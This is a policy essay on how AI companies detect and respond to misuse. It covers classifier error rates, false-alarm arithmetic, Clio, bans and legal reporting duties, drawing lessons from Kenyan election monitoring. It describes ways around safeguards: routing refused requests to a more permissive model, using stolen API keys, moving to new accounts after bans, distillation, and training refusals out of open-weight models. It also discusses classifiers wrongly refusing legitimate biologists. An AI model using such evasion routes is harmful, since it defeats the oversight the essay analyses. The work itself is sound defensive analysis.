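Hacking a company without permission is a crime, so investigators who can establish the facts can recognise it as misuse. Misuse is harder to identify in biology. In May 2026, Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application on making a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible, work that could have served either vaccine or weapons research. Anthropic investigated further because the experiments were to take place at a military institute, and found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude.

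In another case, a reseller's customer took about an hour to draft an entire grant application on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The classifier let it through because the project aimed to weaken the virus. In two other cases, researchers worked on toxins for stated medical purposes. The classifier mostly did not intervene in those cases either, because Anthropic had designed it to keep known mass-casualty weapons away from novices.

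Anthropic banned the accounts in those two cases for using Claude from unsupported regions, and it does not allege that any of the scientists meant harm. A rule about location is much easier to apply than a judgement about intent, and it avoids the vague categories that Ethiopian and American officials abused. But location is a rough substitute for intent, because the rule applies to a cancer researcher in an unsupported region and not to a dangerous researcher in a supported one.

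Anthropic examined 30 days of activity by the users who worried it most, those linked to state institutions in countries it considers adversarial. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The company concluded that the safe way to offer its strongest biology capabilities is through programs for verified users.

### Published error rates

The most useful public error rates come from Anthropic's research on classifiers that block help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reports that the system stopped over 95% of a large set of machine-written attempts to get round Claude's refusals, while increasing the share of ordinary traffic refused by 0.38 percentage points. An early version refused too many harmless requests to be usable. A successor that Anthropic described in January 2026 refused about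 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

Suppose users seek help with such a weapon in 100 of 100 million conversations, and the classifier catches 95 of them. If it also blocks 0.05% of harmless conversations, or about 50,000, then about one block in 530 would be correct. That error rate is tolerable for refusals, but not for bans or referrals.

The average also doesn't show which users are wrongly refused. If biologists' questions made up 0.1% of all traffic and every wrong refusal fell on them, a rate of 0.05% would mean that Claude refused half of their questions. The real share is unknown, but Claude surely wrongly refuses virologists more often than people asking for recipes. Anthropic acknowledges that its newer models restrict a wide range of biology questions with both good and bad uses, and has not published how many scientists this affects.

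Security professionals have the same problem, because testing a company's defences involves much of what an attacker does. Guru and colleagues describe a Cyber Verification Program that lets defenders keep using Claude for such work. This should reduce mistaken refusals for people with an employer to vouch for them. A self-taught researcher in Nairobi would probably find it harder to qualify than an engineer at an American bank.

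Bans can also affect the wrong person. Attackers often use stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model, so their activity appears under the customer's name. One French-speaking hacktivist worked this way for a month, and a ban based only on account behaviour would have cut off the customers whose keys he was using.

### Missing denominators

Guru and colleagues come closest to a systematic count. They studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and scored each from 0 to 100 by how concerning it was. The share that scored medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

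This is weak evidence that hackers in general became more dangerous. The researchers chose the 832 accounts from a larger group of banned accounts because these had enough detail to classify. They concede that better detection may explain part of the increase.

The threat reports also don't give how many accounts classifiers flagged, how many of those accounts investigators cleared, or how many operations the companies discovered only after the damage was done. Anthropic publishes totals of banned accounts and successful appeals separately from its threat reports. Those totals combine hackers with spammers and every other kind of rule-breaker, and successful appeals reveal only the mistakes that users contested.

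Anthropic also gives no detection rates by language. The cases in its September findings involve Persian, Bengali, Russian, Arabic and Chinese, so its investigators can clearly work in many languages. But safety filters did so badly on Hausa and Amharic in AfriGuard's tests that the absence of a Hausa case from a threat report is no evidence that nobody misuses AI in Hausa.

Companies have reasons for some of the secrecy, since exact thresholds would help attackers stay below them and case details can expose victims. But a company could publish yearly totals of accounts flagged, reviewed, banned and reinstated, by broad type of misuse and by language, without either risk.

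### Summaries instead of chats

All this monitoring requires access to what people write. Anthropic has also developed a way to study conversations in bulk without staff reading them, which Alex Tamkin and colleagues described in *Clio* (2024). The process has four main steps:

1. A model notes a few features of each conversation, such as its topic and language, and leaves out private details.
2. Software groups conversations with similar features.
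3. A model writes a title and summary for each group.
4. The system drops groups with too few users or conversations, and a model checks the remaining summaries for private information.

Analysts see only the groups. On invented conversations whose topics the researchers already knew, Clio recovered the right topics 94% of the time.

Clio has already helped find organised misuse, including a network of accounts writing spam for search engines. The accounts used similar instructions, but no single conversation looked alarming. Clio also showed that the ordinary classifiers had wrongly flagged job seekers' CVs, harmless questions about computer security and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons players, and that they sometimes missed harmful content when a user asked for a translation.

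The privacy protection creates the main limitation for early warning. A system that drops small groups will never show one person planning an attack, so it could not have picked out the Tumbler Ridge account. It is suited to finding coordinated campaigns, tracking trends and auditing other classifiers. Before the company can ban the accounts in a suspicious group, somebody has to identify them, which ends the privacy protection for those users. This is still better than reading widely from the start, because most people's conversations never reach a human.

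Programs like Umati could have used something similar. A summary of what 10,000 Kenyans in a county were angry about would have served most of their purposes without a database of names.

### Beyond one company's view

A company sees only the activity on its own service, as Anthropic acknowledged in the espionage case, and by 2026 some users had automated switching between services. If Claude would refuse a request, the platform that served virologists sent it to a competitor's more permissive model. Its software included a test that failed if such a request reached Claude.

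Bans often only delay a determined group. Anthropic closed that platform's accounts in May, and the operator was back within days. Anthropic also accuses the Chinese company Alibaba of using nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities by training on its answers, a method called distillation. When Anthropic banned the accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool of accounts. OpenAI linked more than 15,000 accounts to one such campaign, according to The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026). Kenyans suspected similar displacement when hate speech left text messages, but here the company can see some of it happen.

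TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* mentions one partial remedy, blocking new registrations as well as banning the accounts. Another is sharing indicators of misuse, which the Kenyan case shows can work between competitors. But sharing depends on goodwill, and a company that never looks for misuse has no indicators to share.

Companies also limit what they can monitor by agreeing not to keep some business customers' conversations, an arrangement called zero data retention. Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want this, but the virology platform used it to hide what its users were doing. After the bans, some of those users still had access through customers with zero data retention.

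Companies can't investigate misuse this way when people run open-weight models themselves. The developers of these models publish the weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, so anyone with suitable computers can run a copy without any company seeing the requests. Users can also train away the refusals, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Anthropic argues that distillation makes this worse because a copied model gains abilities without the original's safeguards. Alibaba and Moonshot, both of which Anthropic accuses of distillation, have released open-weight models.

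Anthropic sells a closed model and has a commercial interest in that argument. Open-weight models also have benefits, including privacy and independence from American companies, which matter to users in Africa whom those companies serve poorly. Even so, as open-weight models improve, the accounts that providers catch will increasingly belong to people who were careless, lacked the equipment to run such a model or needed the best one available. Finding the rest will depend on victims, banks, internet companies and police, who can see an attack without seeing the chat used to prepare it.

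### What companies must report

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of the largest AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They have 15 days to report an incident, but 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report.

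Neither law requires companies to report misuse in itself. California's definition of a reportable incident covers deaths or injuries from stolen model weights or loss of control over a model, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. New York's final text closely follows these definitions.

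A user's attack would therefore count only if it was enormous and the model had materially contributed, for instance with expert help on a biological weapon. The 2025 espionage campaign, which involved a handful of break-ins and no known deaths, would almost certainly not have qualified, and neither would a shooting with eight victims. SB 53 also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Anthropic found nearly all of its 2026 cases on its smaller models, so some of those cases may fall outside the law however much damage they did.

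The threshold is high because, if companies had to report every banned hacker, the Office of Emergency Services would receive thousands of files that it could do nothing with. But the law also doesn't require companies to report incidents that are more serious than an ordinary ban but fall short of a catastrophe, which include all of this section's cases. Companies decide for themselves which of those cases to make public and whom to warn. Starting in 2027, California will publish yearly anonymised summaries of the incidents reported to it, but under these definitions the summaries could be almost empty even in a year with many serious attacks.

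## What the cases share, where they differ and what labs and governments can copy

The eight cases differ most in who had the power to act on a flag. The table compares them on that and on four other points.

| Case | What people or software watched | How rare the target was | Who judged | Who could act | Documented error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umati | Kenyan posts, mostly on Facebook | Unknown | Six monitors | Police and the cohesion commission | Monitors filed calls for eviction as merely offensive |
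| Safaricom | Political bulk texts | No known hateful text in 68 requests | Senior managers | Safaricom | A hacker's text got through |
| Uwiano and MAPEMA | Public reports and social media | Unknown | Hotline staff and analysts | Mediators, police, platforms | The official word list included a campaign slogan |
| Liberian forecasts | 242 communities | 16.5% violent | Statistical models | Nobody in the study | 157 false alarms, 5 misses |
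| Hate-speech software | Tweets and Facebook advertisements | About 0.2% of random Nigerian and Kenyan tweets | Classifiers | Platforms | A Hausa greeting scored as hate |
| Ethiopia and the United States | Journalists and foreign students | Unknown | Police and officials | The same governments | Jail for posts that did not match the charge |
| OpenAI and Tumbler Ridge | ChatGPT conversations | Unknown | A classifier, reviewers, managers | OpenAI, and police if told | No referral, and an undetected second account |
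| Hacking investigations | Accounts on AI services | Unknown | Classifiers and investigators | AI companies and warned victims | Break-ins before detection |

The only measured base rates come from Liberia, where interviewers returned to every community, and from the researchers who labelled random tweets. Neither group had police or moderators ready to act on its results. The organisations that could act, including Safaricom, OpenAI and the two governments, have published neither base rates nor recall. So no case provides error counts for every step from a flag to a prevented attack.

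### Patterns and exceptions

Threatening words are far more common than violence. Umati's monitors recorded about 1,400 calls to kill, beat or evict people, but the 2013 election passed without mass killing. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) estimates that Twitter users posted about 11,000 violent hateful tweets in eight languages on one day in 2022. Presumably very few of those led to an attack.

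Ferdinand Waititu's 2012 speech against the Maasai is a counterexample, because three people died in the clashes that followed. His influence and his audience made his words dangerous, as Benesch's test would predict. A chatbot user has no audience, so the comparable evidence would be signs of preparation, such as a named victim or a weapon. But a rule that requires such details would probably have missed the Tumbler Ridge account, and OpenAI no longer requires them.

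Software has been better at sorting messages than at judging them. Half of the hateful tweets in the Twitter audit were among the 3.2% of tweets that the software scored highest, yet no threshold made automatic removal acceptable. Enough people still have to read the results. Tonneau and colleagues calculate that about 1,000 moderators could prevent most engagement with hateful tweets in German, while Arabic would need at least ten times as many. According to the Pulitzer Center, OpenAI has too few reviewers for the millions of messages they have to search.

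Software can judge content well when it only has to recognise a copy. Facebook labelled over 550,000 Kenyan posts using about 300 human fact checks, and companies find known child-abuse images by matching them against a list. Threats are usually new text, so these successes are little evidence of how well software could judge them.

Warnings do little unless someone acts on them. Kenya's spy agency named the places at risk in 2007, and OpenAI's staff discussed the right account in 2025, but neither prevented the violence that followed. Observers in Ghana and campaigners in Nigeria reduced election violence, at least in the places they covered, without detecting any plots. A government with little money should probably pay for trusted mediators before software.

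Monitoring often pushes misconduct elsewhere, as the Ghanaian experiment shows best, but not always far. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that a propaganda operation, probably Russian, had returned to ChatGPT after a ban to write video prompts that seemed intended for other companies' models. Because the operation still needed ChatGPT for part of its work, OpenAI had a second chance to find it.

Companies can also track misuse across services by sharing tips. OpenAI (2025) says a tip from Meta led it to investigate Cambodian accounts that were translating messages for a job scam, in which victims paid fees to release earnings that did not exist.

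A monitor with close ties to prosecutors is open to abuse, as Ethiopia and the United States both showed. The problem predates both cases. OHCHR's *Report of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2013) contains the conclusions of a meeting of experts in Rabat, Morocco. They found that governments left real incitement unpunished and used vague incitement laws to persecute minorities, and that these two failures seemed to occur together in many countries.

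Kenya is a partial exception. Its cohesion commission has sent files to prosecutors for well over a decade, and critics usually complain that these files achieve too little. Police charged two members of parliament over insults to the president, but the High Court stopped the commission from listing two political phrases as hateful. Independent courts seem to matter more here than the distance between the monitor and the prosecutor. Using a private monitor does not solve the problem either, because American officials took most of their names from a private website.

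### Where the analogy fails

Election monitors know roughly when and where to look, because the voting date is public, the rival groups are known, and most of the speech that worries people is meant for an audience. Umati could therefore hire a few monitors for eight months and choose them by language. An AI company has to watch all year, in every country it serves, for people who may not belong to any faction. It also cannot build a network of mediators in every town.

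Privacy also prevents bystanders from helping. Kenyans could ridicule a hateful tweet or photograph a church to disprove a rumour because they saw the posts. Bystanders don't see a conversation with a chatbot, so only the chatbot can answer immediately. O'Leary promised that OpenAI would direct users in distress to local help. This is closer to Sisi ni Amani's text messages than to policing, but a reply from software has less standing than one from a neighbour.

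Outsiders also can't check the system as they can with public posts. Researchers could draw random tweets and compare Twitter's decisions with their own labels, but a random sample of private chats would expose thousands of harmless people's conversations to strangers.

In some respects the company is better placed than Umati's monitors were, because a conversation may contain an actual plan, which a hateful post seldom does. The Florida man whom OpenAI reported had noted his former girlfriend's hobbies and the places she often went, according to 박. He had described a plan to wait for her in the car park of a sports facility, shoot her if she rejected him and then kill himself. Umati's monitors had far less information when a stranger on Facebook demanded that an ethnic group leave.

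An AI company can also refuse a request or close an account without persuading anyone else to act, whereas Uwiano's staff depended on mediators and the police. But the company's own product may have encouraged the user, and a full account of what happened could help the people suing it. Election monitors also had reasons to exaggerate their success, but nobody could accuse them of helping to plan an attack.

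Governments that search public posts have more in common with the African programs than AI companies do. They can use local knowledge, publish their methods and let researchers repeat the work. They also control the police, so their mistakes are more dangerous than a company's.

### Ten million conversations

Both kinds of monitoring look for rare events, so false alarms can outnumber real threats. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company screens 10 million conversations and 100 of them contain a real threat. Its classifier flags 90% of the real threats and 0.1% of the other conversations. Reviewers read everything it flags and pass on 90% of the real threats and 5% of the false alarms.

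| Stage | Real threats | Harmless conversations | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 9,999,900 | 1 in 100,000 |
| After the classifier | 90 | 10,000 | 1 in 112 |
| After the reviewers | 81 | 500 | 1 in 7 |

The classifier increases the share of real threats among the remaining conversations about 900-fold, and the reviewers increase it about another 16-fold. Even so, six of every seven people the reviewers refer have threatened nobody. The classifier also misses ten real threats, and the reviewers miss another nine.

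The example's assumptions are optimistic. In the Twitter audit, catching half of the hateful tweets meant flagging 3.2% of all tweets. Anthropic's classifier for weapons questions wrongly refused a smaller share of ordinary traffic than the example assumes, but it had a much narrower target. Reviewers may also do worse than in the example. If they passed on 20% of the false alarms instead of 5%, they would pass on 2,000 false alarms, and only one in 26 of the cases they passed on would be real.

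Reading the 10,090 flagged conversations at five minutes each would take about 840 hours, or a week's work for 21 people. A second reviewer would read only the 581 that remain after the first review. If the second reviewer had the same error rates as the first reviewers, and their mistakes were independent, 73 real threats and 25 false alarms would be left, a precision of about 74%.

Real reviewers would not make independent mistakes, because the conversations that fooled the first would tend to confuse the second too. If the second reviewer let through half of the false alarms, precision would be about 23%. Tonneau and colleagues recommend several independent reviews, with specific training and clear guidelines. Extra reviews should help most when the reviewers know different things. A Hausa speaker and a threat assessor will probably catch more of each other's errors than two people from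 the same team.

In the example, 10 million conversations would produce 581 referrals. ChatGPT handles far more than 10 million conversations a day, but OpenAI made a little over two referrals a day in the third quarter of 2026. Its practice must be much stricter than the example, or its search much narrower.

### Responses to match the evidence

Whether a precision of one in seven is good enough depends on the response. With 81 real threats and 500 false alarms, a response is worthwhile if it does more good in one real case than harm in about six mistaken ones. If the company acted on the classifier alone, the good done in one real case would have to outweigh the harm from 111 mistakes.

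| Evidence | Flags that are real, in the example | Suitable response | What a mistake costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 1 in 112 | More cautious answers, fewer weapons details, a helpline number | A less useful answer |
| One reviewer | 1 in 7 | A warning, an ended chat, a short pause, sometimes an alert to a parent or chosen contact | Embarrassment and lost access |
| Two reviewers | Between 1 in 4 and 3 in 4 | A permanent ban, or a police visit to check on someone | A lost account or a frightening visit |
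| Reviewers plus evidence from outside the chat | Depends on that evidence | A search or arrest with a judge's approval | Possibly weeks in custody |

OpenAI already uses much of this range. Its *Transparency and content moderation* lists warnings, limits on sharing content and account termination. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) describes the milder measures the company announced in October 2026. When recent chats show warning signs, ChatGPT will be more careful with information that someone could misuse. It will also give all users, whatever their age or reason for asking, less detail about how past mass attackers got their weapons.

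That last restriction doesn't depend on identifying dangerous people, so it has no false positive rate in the usual sense. Historians, journalists and novelists lose some detail, though they can find much of it elsewhere. The planned limits for teenagers do depend on a classifier, because OpenAI has to guess who is under 18. Rijo points out that the company has not committed to publishing how often it guesses wrong.

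The table orders responses by how much they harm an innocent user, not by how well they stop a dangerous one. A ban inconveniences a novelist but may not stop an attacker, who can open another account, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter did. A company that bans someone for violence should therefore decide at the same time whether anyone outside the company needs to know. If a user names a victim and says "tonight", the company can't wait for a second reviewer. Such threats are probably real much more often than the average flag, so a faster rule for them is consistent with the arithmetic.

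### The Rabat test

Legal punishment needs a narrower definition than a monitor uses to decide what to read. The best-known one is in the Rabat Plan of Action, which came out of a meeting in Rabat in October 2012. OHCHR, the UN's human rights office, had first held workshops in Vienna, Nairobi, Bangkok and Santiago, and 45 experts took part in the process. The plan has a six-part test for deciding when incitement to hatred is serious enough to be a crime. The table applies the test to Waititu's speech and to the Facebook posts for which an Ethiopian court jailed Mukhtar Sheikh Mohammed.

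| Factor | Waititu's speech | Mukhtar's posts |
|---|---|---|
| Context | A year of deadly communal clashes in Kenya | Complaints about local services |
| Speaker | A member of parliament | A freelance journalist |
| Intent | For a court to decide | Apparently to report a shortage |
| Content and form | A demand that an ethnic group leave | A statement that a hospital lacked equipment |
| Extent | A public rally | Public posts |
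| Likelihood of harm, including how soon | High, and clashes followed | None evident |

A statement must meet all six Rabat criteria to be a crime, according to guidance for UN field offices in the Carter Center's collection of election standards. Mukhtar's posts fail at least three. Benesch's test for dangerous speech is easier to meet because it doesn't require all of its factors. A monitoring team can use Benesch's test to decide what deserves attention, but a prosecutor should have to satisfy the Rabat criteria.

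OHCHR also sets out a graded response for states, separating speech that should be a crime, speech that might justify a civil lawsuit, and speech that warrants neither but still raises concerns about tolerance. Kenya's 2022 word list left unclear whether using a listed phrase was an offence or merely unwelcome.

The test has influential supporters. In another text in the Carter Center's collection, a UN special rapporteur urges states to define banned speech strictly, adopt the Rabat interpretations and reserve criminal law for the most serious cases. FORUM-ASIA (2019), a review by an Asian human-rights network, describes how UN bodies and the European Court of Human Rights have used the plan. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews some of the company's moderation decisions, has also used the six factors.

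Kenya's cohesion commission would object that the bar for conviction is already too high. The objection has some merit, because coded speech makes intent hard to prove, and a requirement of imminent harm can excuse months of preparation by politicians. But the commission can respond to that kind of speech with mediation or public criticism, which don't require a conviction.

AI companies can't simply adopt the test, because it concerns public advocacy. A private plan to shoot a classmate has no audience, so it would fail the test's extent criterion however serious it was. But companies can copy the requirement to establish several separate facts before taking the most severe step. Before referring a user to the police, a company might require signs that a real person or place is at risk, that the user intends harm and isn't writing fiction, and that the user has made preparations or keeps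 returning to the idea. The user's political opinions should not count toward a referral.

Monitors that work from a narrow list of categories can miss other harms. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation in 2025, and did not see how many other disturbing conversations were happening. Some users had lost touch with reality, and the chatbot had offered to help some plan a suicide. A company can reduce this risk by looking for new kinds of harm in anonymous summaries, as Anthropic does with Clio, while still punishing users only on narrow grounds.

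### Error rates by language

The European Union has gone furthest in requiring companies to publish data on their errors. Its Digital Services Act makes online platforms report indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated moderation, and the largest must break these down by official EU language. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* shows that the reporting rules already apply to ChatGPT. The letter contains no error rates and refers readers to separate data files. No official EU language is indigenous to Africa, so Hausa and Amharic speakers gain little from the breakdown.

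Average error rates can hide much worse results in one language. Suppose that one million of the 10 million conversations are in a language the system handles badly, and ten of these contain real threats. The classifier catches half of the threats and wrongly flags 1% of the other conversations. Reviewers relying on machine translation pass on 60% of the real threats and 20% of the false alarms. The company would then refer three real threats and about 2,000 harmless people. All the other languages together would produce about 450 false referrals. Speakers of a language with a tenth of the traffic would therefore receive more than four-fifths of the false referrals, and most of the real threats in that language would be missed.

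Companies could publish false alarms and successful appeals by language but give detailed recall figures only to auditors, because attackers could use published recall figures to choose the language with the weakest protection. False-alarm figures would help attackers much less.

Recall is also much harder to measure. If one conversation in 100,000 contains a threat, staff would have to read about five million random conversations to find 50 threats, which would be expensive and seriously intrude on users' privacy. A better method is to have native speakers write realistic threats and harmless look-alikes and run them through the system, much as AfriGuard did. This test would overestimate recall if the invented threats were easier to spot than real ones, but it would reveal a language in which the classifier barely works.

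### Native-speaker reviewers

Umati recruited its monitors by mother tongue, and AfriHate recommends that native or near-native speakers check whatever software flags. Meta said during the war in Ethiopia that it had reviewers for four of the country's languages. Fluent speakers are needed because a translation program would render words such as *madoadoa* and *aboki* as "spots" and "friend", missing their hateful use.

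Speaking the language doesn't guarantee good judgement, though. The native speakers who labelled AfriHate often disagreed, and a reviewer may belong to one side of the dispute. In a small language community, the reviewer might know the user. Hiding names and pairing reviewers from different communities would reduce both problems.

A company can't employ enough reviewers to cover every language at all hours. It could keep permanent reviewers for widely used languages and have specialists on call for the others. Where nobody can read a conversation properly, the company should limit itself to mild responses, because a referral based on a machine translation is little better than one based on the classifier alone.

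### Separation from prosecutors

Umati kept some distance from prosecutors, and iHub's goals for its second phase included finding "non-punitive, citizen-centred approaches" to dangerous speech. That distance probably makes people more willing to cooperate, and it keeps the names of people whose speech is only offensive out of police files.

Complete separation would be a mistake. In Tumbler Ridge, the police and OpenAI each held part of the evidence. The question is how much information is shared and what the recipient may do with it. According to Rijo, OpenAI's report on the Brazilian farmer went first to the FBI, which sent it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The company can't control how a report is used after it has passed through two governments.

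One possible model is the American clearing house for child-abuse reports, a non-profit that takes reports from companies and passes them to the police. A similar body for violent threats could employ threat assessors, ask the police what they already know about a person and discard weak cases. It would need strict limits on how long it kept names, or its records would become another list for officials to search. It would also cause delay, so urgent threats should still go straight to the police.

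Companies should at least publish their threshold for referrals to the police. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* notes that Anthropic had made two such referrals without publishing its threshold. OpenAI disclosed its rule in August 2025, but Futurism's Noor Al-Sibai reported that it was buried in a long post about mental health and that many readers were furious. Some of them would have objected to any such rule, but people who learn of monitoring that way have good reason to wonder what else the company hasn't told them.

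### Appeals, audits and end dates

Users can already appeal against an OpenAI ban, and the Digital Services Act gives people in the EU a right to complain and to take some disputes to an outside body. Allowing an appeal before a police referral would warn the attacker if the threat were real. But a company could tell the user once the police had closed the matter, and delete or correct the record if the referral was wrong. The police should be able to ask for a longer delay, because victims may need protection from a user who learns of the report.

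The speed of an appeal matters as much as the right to one. Kenya's High Court quashed the listing of the two phrases when most of the campaign was over. An appeal against an account ban during an election should take days, not months.

Outside audits are valuable because an organisation's own account of its work can mislead. In its transparency report for the second half of 2021, Twitter presented hate speech as one of the categories it acted on most. But Tonneau and colleagues found that hateful tweets were hardly more likely to disappear than other tweets. They could check this because Twitter still gave researchers extensive access to its data in 2022. By contrast, OpenAI will select the examples and figures in its planned six-monthly safety report.

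The Digital Services Act also makes the largest platforms pay for an independent audit every year. Auditors paid by the company they audit have a reason to be lenient, and they may check that a procedure exists without testing whether it works. For an AI company, a useful audit would include the planted test cases and a sample of closed referrals. The auditors would need to see some private conversations, but far fewer than the company's own reviewers do.

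If emergency monitoring has an end date, the people who introduced it must defend it again to extend it. Kenya's regulator still lists a version of the rules for political text messages that it introduced in 2012. The European Union put an end date on its law allowing messaging services to search voluntarily for child sexual abuse material. Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) reports the latest renewal, which still exempts end-to-end encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal.

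The law requires the European Commission to report on whether the scanning is proportionate and whether better technology is reducing false positives. Patrick Breyer's *Chat control evaluation report* quotes the Commission's 2025 review as finding that "available data are insufficient" to judge proportionality. Breyer campaigns against the scanning, so his wider conclusions need some caution. The renewal went ahead after that review. A stronger rule would make renewal depend on the figures, so a program would lapse automatically if its operators had not measured their errors.

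Election monitoring should not end on election day, because disputes over a result can last for weeks and violence can come late, as some did around Kenya's 2013 vote. An AI company can't set an end date for monitoring as a whole, because misuse can happen at any time. But it could set one for each new category it searches for, and drop the category after a year if reviewers had found almost nothing but false alarms.
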